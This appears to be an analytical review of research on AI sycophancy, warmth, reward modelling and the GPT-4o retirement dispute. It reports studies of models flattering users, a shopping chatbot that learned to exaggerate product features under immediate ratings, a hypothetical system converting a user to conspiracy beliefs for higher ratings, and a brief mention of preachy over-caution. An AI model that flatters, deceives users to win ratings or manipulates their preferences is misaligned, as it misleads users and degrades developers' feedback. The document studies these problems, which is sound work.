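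People liked the sycophantic model more, and it left them less inclined to repair the relationship. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. In their comments, people often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair.

The preference is weaker evidence than the effect on behaviour. There was no neutral version, so the experiment compared people who got the flattering model with people whose chatbot had condemned them. Even against that alternative, the preference for the flattering model was only half a point on a seven-point scale, and a chatbot that tactfully mentioned the other person's point of view might have done just as well. But each participant saw only one version, so Hsee and Zhang's distinction bias can't explain the result.

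Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, well above the third expected by chance. They usually said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version tended to say that its advice was the most objective.

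People can like a chatbot less when it flatters them more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before deciding, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic version. People rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed slightly less willing to use it again, although that difference could be due to chance.

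On average, the ordinary chatbot moved people's decisions closer together instead of pushing them further in the direction they were leaning, presumably because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Extra sycophancy weakened this benefit but did not turn it into harm. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

These results can be reconciled with those of Cheng and colleagues. Cheng's team compared support with condemnation in personal quarrels, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, mostly in decisions about money and policy. People could want some support, especially in a quarrel, and still find too much of it useless. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level people like best. That would also help explain why someone might complain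 about the April update and then miss GPT-4o in August.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

Many protesters said they missed GPT-4o's warmth, not its flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a developer can add warmth without flattery. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. Its instructions, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring language and validate the user's feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. The researchers then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

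On four sets of questions with checkable answers, the original models made errors between 4% and 35% of the time. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

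Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. This suggests that warmth, rather than further training in itself, raised the warm models' error rates, although warm and cold replies may differ in other ways.

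Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused the loss of accuracy instead. They trained three models on about ten times as many conversations of the same kind, and added a version trained on the original, unrewritten replies. This version lost about as much accuracy as the warm one, and sometimes more. For example, Llama's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of reply.

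The two teams used different amounts of data, which may be why they disagree. Training on thousands of old ChatGPT conversations could do so much damage by itself that the effect of warmth is hard to see. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues' next experiment is more informative. They built a smaller set of examples that matched their test tasks and made two versions of it. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject, so replies to mathematics questions were direct and replies to distressed people were warm. The table shows how often each model answered honestly on a test that pressured it to say something false.

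| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models were less honest after training on uniformly warm replies than after training on a mixture of tones. The test had only 125 questions, so the difference for DeepSeek could easily be noise, but the differences for the other two are larger. Despite the paper's title, these figures suggest that indiscriminate warmth does make models less honest, and that a developer can avoid part of that loss by choosing when a model should be warm.

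### Keeping the warmth and losing the flattery

People react differently to a warm tone and to agreement, which suggests that a model could be warm without agreeing. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote a friendly and a machine-like version of every reply. The style did not significantly affect whether people thought they were in the right or were willing to apologise. The harm came from what the reply said about their behaviour. A warm chatbot that told people they had been unfair would presumably have done less harm.

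Building such a chatbot is harder. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark, scores models on 390 conversations in which agreement would be sycophantic and 110 in which the user deserves validation. With their ordinary settings, models often flattered users but rarely failed to support those who deserved it. When the researchers told the models to stick to the facts, sycophancy fell in all eight, but seven more often failed to give warranted support. About half of the new failures were severe. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth increased these failures in two of the four models tested with it.

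Warmth and sycophancy seem to overlap inside a model. Researchers can shift a model's behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to its internal activity as it processes text. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers had mathematically removed the overlap between the warmth and sycophancy vectors.

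OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy and may have accidentally made the same trade. If so, the protesters who said they had lost real support and the critics who said the protesters had lost flattery could both have been right, sometimes about the same reply. OpenAI later added phrases such as "good question", which would have restored some warm wording but not the support.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

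Most of these experiments involved a single conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. These participants were representative of the UK population by age, gender and race. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered another survey about a month later.

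The researchers used a steering vector to control how much the chatbot, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, sought a relationship with the user. At one layer of the model, they replaced the internal activity h with

h + λv

where v is the vector and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in getting to know the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as Meta had released it. About 400 people talked to each of five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Ordinary written instructions would have been simpler, but people can talk a model out of those. In a check with simulated users who asked for a different style, models that relied on instructions changed their behaviour by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

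The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

In the first session, people found the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from people getting used to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

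If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have vanished after about 11 more sessions. However, such changes often slow down, as the change in people's reactions to advertisements did in Google's experiments, so the lead might have settled at 2 or 3 points. Enjoyment of Zandstra's meat sauce declined in a similar way, but that experiment had no plain alternative that people could have come to like more.

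People did not find the warm versions more helpful. The average difference over the month was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3), and it did not change significantly over time. Participants could evidently enjoy talking to a chatbot without finding it more useful. A company that asked people only which chatbot they liked would not have learned this.

People liked the moderately warm version, at λ = 0.5, best. They liked the warmest version less, perhaps because it seemed strange for a chatbot to be so emotional or to describe a life it hadn't had. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28 and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. If their scale is right, developers were approaching the level that people in the trial liked best.

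### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the desire to seek it again. The two usually go together, but some people with addictions, for example, want a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting partly by asking participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. People with warm chatbots reported about 6 points more sadness on average, and the difference grew during the month. Sadness also increased among people with cold chatbots. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. By the end, people with warm chatbots were also about 6 points more interested in finding AI companionship in the future.

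Besides recording what participants said, the researchers let them choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-session studies. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but they were also fairly common with the coldest, so warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly overall.

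People's growing attachment came with no measurable benefit. Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this effect weakened over the month. By the end, the warm and cold groups did not differ in anxiety, depression, loneliness or general wellbeing. The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. People who had discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

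Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency, which may be too strong. Individual ratings are noisy, and if everyone's ratings had drifted up or down at random, about a quarter of people would have shown this pattern anyway. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters.

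These findings weaken both sides' arguments in the GPT-4o dispute. A developer that relies on first impressions will overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model over time. Some people who found GPT-5 cold in its first week would probably have liked it more by the fourth, as trial participants did with the cold versions, so the early complaints are weaker evidence of a lasting loss.

But long use doesn't simply correct the mistake. After a month, people with warm chatbots were sadder to part with them and no better off. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o for a year may therefore want to keep it partly because they have used it for so long, so their wish to keep it is not by itself evidence that it serves them well. It isn't evidence of harm either, since liking and wanting most often rose together in the trial, and it is sensible to be attached to something useful.

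It is also unclear whether flattery wears off as warmth did. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of 1,364 Americans, some participants discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than the neutral group from the start, and the gap grew. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was faster with warm chatbots.

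The trials differ in country, length and what the researchers varied, so there are several possible explanations. One is that jokes and displays of affection become repetitive, while agreement changes with whatever the user has just said. If so, short tests would not overrate flattery as they do warmth, and longer tests would not keep a developer from choosing a sycophantic model.

The sycophantic chatbot also seems to have made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Its users scored 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. They were also more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, and almost as inclined to turn to it as to friends and family. These effects are small, but the experiment lasted three weeks, and many people used GPT-4o for far longer.

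### How far the trials apply to GPT-4o

Kirk and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot on a schedule, for a few minutes at a time, about subjects they chose from a list. People who sign up for a study are also less likely to become attached than people who turned to GPT-4o because they were lonely or liked writing with it. The average effects in the study could therefore be far smaller than the effects on the people who protested. They could also be larger than the effects on someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for recipes.

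The trial used one open model from 2024, and the warm and cold versions were further apart than two successive ChatGPT models probably are. The steering also raised the model's sycophancy score, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5 in the researchers' own tests. Participants with warm chatbots may therefore have been responding partly to flattery, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of warmth.

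Memory is another difference. In the trial, people noticed it, but it had almost no effect on how much they liked the chatbot. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before a question made inappropriate agreement about 7 percentage points more common. Someone who had used ChatGPT for a year with its memory on may have been getting a more agreeable GPT-4o than a new user or a participant in a blind test would.

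Most importantly, nobody in these trials had a chatbot they had chosen replaced by another. Participants knew from the start when their access would end. We can learn from these experiments how people's feelings about one chatbot change over time, but not how they react when the chatbot itself changes, or whether they would notice an unannounced change.

### A blinded switch

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would recruit people who already use a chatbot for their own purposes and who agree in advance that the model may change. For the first six weeks, half would use the old model and half the new one, both under the same neutral name. The researchers would then secretly switch half of each group to the other model.

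Unlike the Google-style test, in which everyone ends up with the same model, this design has people moving in both directions. That makes it possible to separate the quality of the models from the cost of any change. Suppose that ratings fall by 6 points among people who move from the old model to the new one, and by 2 points among people who move from the new model to the old one, after subtracting any change among those who stayed put. If s is the cost of switching and q is the old model's advantage, then

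s + q = 6 and s − q = 2

so s is 4 and q is 2. Two thirds of the drop that users of the old model experienced would be due to the disruption and one third to the new model. A company that saw only its own customers, all of whom had moved from old to new, would see the 6 and have no way to divide it. (The calculation assumes that switching is equally disruptive in both directions.)

The researchers would also need to vary what they tell participants. Half the participants in every group, including those whose model stayed the same, would read that the company had replaced their model. The four interpretations of the GPT-4o protest predict different results.

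| Reading | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Real regression | Moving to the new model lowers ratings more than moving to the old one, and the old model gives better help |
| Sycophancy withdrawal | Ratings change in the same way, but the old model is less accurate or leads to worse decisions |
| Short-exposure artifact | People rate the new model higher in the first days and lower after several weeks |
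| Loss of choice | A secret switch changes little, but news of a replacement lowers ratings even when the model is the same |

To judge how good the help was, independent graders would have to check a sample of the advice, and the researchers would have to ask people later how their decisions had turned out.

Regular users might recognise the old model, so the researchers should ask participants at the end which model they thought they had used, and check whether the results hold for those who guessed wrong. Both models would also need access to the same stored memories, or people might blame the new one for forgetting things about them.

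The experiment would have to be large. With about 400 people per group, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 4 points or more out of 100 in average ratings. GPT-4o and GPT-5's chat model were so close in blind tests that the real difference might be smaller than that. A few thousand participants would be a lot for a university study but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

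Outside researchers can no longer run this experiment with GPT-4o, but OpenAI could run a simpler version before it retires another model. It would ask for volunteers among the model's regular users, move a random half of them to the replacement a month early, and tell all of them only that they might have been moved.

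## What a reward model learns from brief judgments

OpenAI could learn from an experiment like that how its users responded to one replacement. But quick reactions to single answers would still be part of the training data for its next model. People give those reactions before they know how the advice will turn out or how they will feel about the model in a month. The reward model then combines everyone's reactions into one score per answer. The people reacting may also have acquired their tastes from an earlier model.

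### First impressions and lasting value

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 7.4 points more engaging on average over the month. A developer who relied on the first session would have overstated the average lead over the month by about half.

Ordinary preference data resembles the first-session rating, r₁. A developer presumably cares more about the average over the T sessions in which someone uses the model:

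(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

In the trial, the warm chatbots led on both measures, so using either one would have resulted in the same choice. The difference between the measures matters when warmth has a drawback. Suppose it also makes a model less accurate, and users would put that loss at 9 points if they could see it. The warm model would still be ahead by 2 points (11 − 9) on first-session ratings, but behind by 1.6 (7.4 − 9) over the month.

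Training can magnify the error. In the earlier example, a score gap of 1 and a β of 3 raised one type of answer from 20% to 83%. If brief ratings inflate the gap to 1.5, that type rises to 96%, leaving the other type at 4% when it should be 17%.

The subject of a conversation had a similar effect in the trial. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters rated their chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed politics did. Over the month, that difference averaged about half a point, which could be chance, and the people who discussed personal matters rated their chatbot 4 points less helpful than the politics group did.

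Quick ratings also come too early to reflect the consequences of advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations with Claude that could distort someone's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

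Ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had already acted against their own values. This is less informative than it sounds, because one of the signs was regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. More worryingly, users who had apparently adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, and they may never have found out that it was false.

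A reward model does not necessarily learn this bias in full. Sharma and colleagues had one of Anthropic's reward models pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited harmful answers of this kind. The share of harmful replies changed little. Training with that reward model would probably not have made the problem worse, but it would not have fixed it.

### One score for everybody

In Surge AI's blind test, GPT-4o beat GPT-5's chat model in about 53% of the votes that picked a winner. A reward model fitted to such votes would score GPT-4o's answers ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 points higher. The gap would be the same whether everyone was nearly indifferent or 53% of people always preferred GPT-4o and 47% always preferred GPT-5. If people are nearly indifferent, it hardly matters which model OpenAI keeps, but if they have firm preferences, either choice leaves about half of them with the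 model they like less.

A developer could distinguish indifferent people from people with firm tastes by asking each person twice. Indifferent people would make the same choice both times only about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50), while people with firm tastes would always do so. But a standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answers as input, so it can't use this information even if the developer has it.

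*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that standard training on preference data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another available answer, regardless of how strong the preference is.

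Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is then worth

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points

on average. But four out of five raters vote against it, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 points below leaving it out, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

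More votes would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters always pick the answer they like better, no method can reliably recover average value from comparisons alone. Real raters are less consistent, which helps. The weaker their preference, the more often they pick the other answer, so the frequency of their choices gives some indication of how strong their preferences are.

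*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formula for the worst-case result when raters are inconsistent. If people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 73% of the time, the answer with the highest Borda count provides at least 85% of the best possible average value. If they choose it 99% of the time, that minimum falls to about 18%.

The winner can also depend on which other answers are available. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three people rank blue first, red second and green third, while two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue beats red by three votes to two. Across all the pairs, however, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two, because nobody ranks red last. A reward model would therefore rank red first, but without green it would rank blue first.

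The 2026 review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this tendency to favour compromises could make models feel like "the safe average" even without safety training. The complaint that GPT-5.2 was "too corporate, too 'safe'" fits this prediction, but nobody has traced that model's manner to pooled votes.

One proposed repair is to give some comparisons more weight. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that this can make the scores agree with the majority's choice in each pair, provided those choices don't contradict one another. That would put blue first, but it wouldn't help the low-income students, because the majority would still outvote them.

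Siththaranjan and colleagues instead built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. They trained it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%, and the model became only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The method favours answers that score acceptably by every standard, which makes sense for dangerous requests but could make a chatbot's personality blander.

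Giving more weight to strong feelings would help GPT-4o's most devoted users, but it would also reward exaggeration. Even without this weighting, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting what they like. For instance, an organised movement could give a thumbs-down to every reply from a new model.

### Tastes that the old model helped to form

Better surveys can't fully solve the problem if using a model changes what people want. Suppose people who have used a warm model for a year would rate it 8 out of 10 and a plainer one 5, while people who have used the plainer model for a year would rate it 7 and the warm one 6. Each group would prefer the model it already uses, so even an accurate survey would favor whichever model the company launched first.

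These numbers are invented, but Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that use can change what people want. A month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in future AI companionship, while a single session had no clear effect a month later. People with warm chatbots also saw them as more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 14 points out of 100. But familiarity doesn't strengthen every preference, since people came to enjoy the warm chatbots less.

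Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied what happens when training treats changeable preferences as fixed. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is

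−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

which beats leaving him alone. A system that maximises his ratings over time will therefore convert him.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone may not show whether a person's earlier or later self is right. In Bob's case, it seems obvious that his original opinion should decide the matter. But the same numbers could apply to someone who hates exercise until a coach gets them into the habit, and most of us would then side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for judging an AI system and found a serious flaw in each. The table applies five of these standards to someone who has used GPT-4o for a year.

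| Whose judgment counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards a model for making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end of the year | Ignores earlier objections, however the model overcame them |
| The user's before the year began | Locks in opinions that the user may have had good reason to change |
| The user's if they had never had the model | Is hard to know, and ignores ways in which the model improved their judgment |
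| The developer's view of the user's true interests | Requires the developer to decide what those are |

Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary preference-based training for chatbots is closest to judging from the end, because raters look back at a finished answer. A model can then earn a higher rating by persuading the rater, including through flattery.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious standard lets an AI system act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if it did nothing. In Bob's case, that means doing nothing. A GPT-4o user's earlier and later selves might also disagree about so much that the standard would let a chatbot say almost nothing. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first deciding which wishes count.

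### Asking again later

One remedy is to collect ratings after people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping chatbots, using another language model to play the customer and supply the ratings for training. The simulated customer rated one chatbot's conversations as soon as it had made a decision, and the other's only after learning whether the product it had bought met its needs.

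The researchers then had 200 people use the finished chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after they learned whether their purchase was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
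| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was much worse. It had learned to exaggerate from training on such ratings, for example by claiming that a product had a feature it lacked.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a lot when the outcome is a plain fact, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. But customers in the study couldn't check the chatbot's claims before deciding, which made immediate ratings especially unreliable. Outcomes are also rarely so clear. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice, for example, may never know whether it was the right decision.

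The outcomes used in training were also simulated. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives a chatbot no reason to mislead people, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told them. They concede that more complicated situations would need a more elaborate method.

Users who rate a conversation later can take more of its effects into account, but the chatbot may still have influenced their judgment. Someone who never discovers that a chatbot convinced them of a falsehood may be grateful for the conversation.

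Other researchers want feedback over longer periods. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking people to judge an answer again after they have acted on it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning measures of changes in users, such as lost skills, into rewards or limits for training. Neither proposal is evidence that such training works, and the second would require a company to monitor its users' minds quite closely.

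It would also be hard to tell which replies affected the rating. If someone rates a model once a month after 100 conversations, one bad conversation will barely affect the rating, and a bad week at work could easily affect it more. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning people to whole models, as Google did with its advertisements. But that would only help it choose between a few finished models, not score the thousands of answers it needs for training.

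Training a system to look further ahead can also make its influence on users worse. Carroll and colleagues note that a system trained to look one step ahead can't learn a form of persuasion that takes ten steps. A system that looks further ahead can learn it and has time to benefit from it. But looking further ahead also exposes harm that users eventually notice. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the site less later.

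What a long-term measure tracks matters as much as the length of time it covers. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It also tracked whether users returned, a measure that covers more than a single answer but on which the flattering update of April 2025 had done well.

### Written rules

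Developers can also write rules for how a model should behave and score its answers against them. A rule can protect a minority that would lose a vote, for instance by requiring the college chatbot to mention grants, and it stays the same when users' tastes change. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to break up with their boyfriend rather than give an answer, though raters in a hurry might well prefer a straight answer.

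Rules don't automatically account for effects that build up over time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that developers generally still apply rules to one output at a time. Every reply to a lonely person could be kind and accurate while the conversations as a whole made that person more dependent.

Well-meant scoring rules can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose scoring instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them made inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more common. The experiment doesn't show that well-meant rules usually have this effect, because the researchers deliberately picked values that were likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

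### Letting users choose the tone

Sam Altman drew a different lesson from the GPT-4o protest, writing in a post quoted by 9to5Mac that OpenAI needed to get to "a world with more per-user customization of model personality". When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it pointed to new base styles such as Friendly and to controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

Letting users choose a style is the most direct answer to the problem of pooling. If 53% of people firmly prefer one style and 47% another, a single model can suit at most 53%, while a setting could suit everyone. But the setting would have to reproduce what people liked about the older model. A Friendly setting may restore GPT-4o's cheerfulness without making the new model as good at continuing someone's novel. Many users also never change a setting, so the company still has to choose a default tone for them.

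A tone setting doesn't solve the problem of time, because people may choose a tone on first impressions. The setting may also strengthen the older model's influence on what they want. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people liked the moderately warm version best, and it also produced the most attachment and the most interest in future AI companionship. If people pick the setting they enjoy most, many could end up with the one that most shapes their later preferences.

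Personalisation can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this when they gave models a profile of the user or earlier conversations, even another person's. Long analytical text with nothing personal in it slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, but not in every model. Llama 4 Scout's profiles did not have this effect, perhaps because it wrote them badly, and information about the user did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic.

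Both studies examine what a model knows about its user, which is separate from a warmth setting. A company might be able to offer a warmer tone safely while being more careful with memory. It would still need to test accuracy at each warmth setting, because training models to be warm made them less accurate in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether developers may override a preference

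With all these remedies, a developer still has to decide what to do when users want something that seems bad for them. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that serving people well can require discomfort, uncertainty or disagreement. Users may rate a model lower for these at the time, so a developer that follows only the ratings will train the model to avoid them.

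The best argument for overriding a rating is that people often don't know what they are rating. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study were satisfied with a chatbot that had misled them, and changed their minds once they learned this. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often thought the sycophantic chatbot was objective. A developer that makes such a model more honest gives people something closer to what they thought they had.

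The opposing view is that adults are entitled to run their own lives. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written specifications, includes a rule that a model should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of determining what is good for them". Users live with the results of their choices, and treating them as unable to cope is usually wrong as well as disrespectful. Sharma and colleagues, despite their worries about thumbs-up ratings, also warn that an AI system can disempower people by substituting its values for theirs. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's replies could be "overly cautious or preachy".

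A company may also be biased when it judges its users' interests. It may find it convenient to call a model unhealthy if the model is expensive to run, or helpful if the model keeps people subscribed.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Under the rule in *SIGMA*, a model should point out risks the user may have missed, then respect their choice. Sharma and colleagues would put immediate safety ahead of autonomy in an acute crisis. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* calls for training to account for long-term effects, but rejects replacing people's immediate preferences with "a single fixed conception of long-term welfare".

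They are more likely to disagree about someone who understands the risks and still wants the warmer model. The case for overriding this user is weak. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot did not improve wellbeing on average, but they found no clear harm either, and people are free to enjoy many things that don't improve their mental health.

The case is stronger for flattery than for a friendly tone. Someone can enjoy a friendly tone even if they know it is a setting. But if they know that a model praises every business plan, its praise can't help them judge their own.
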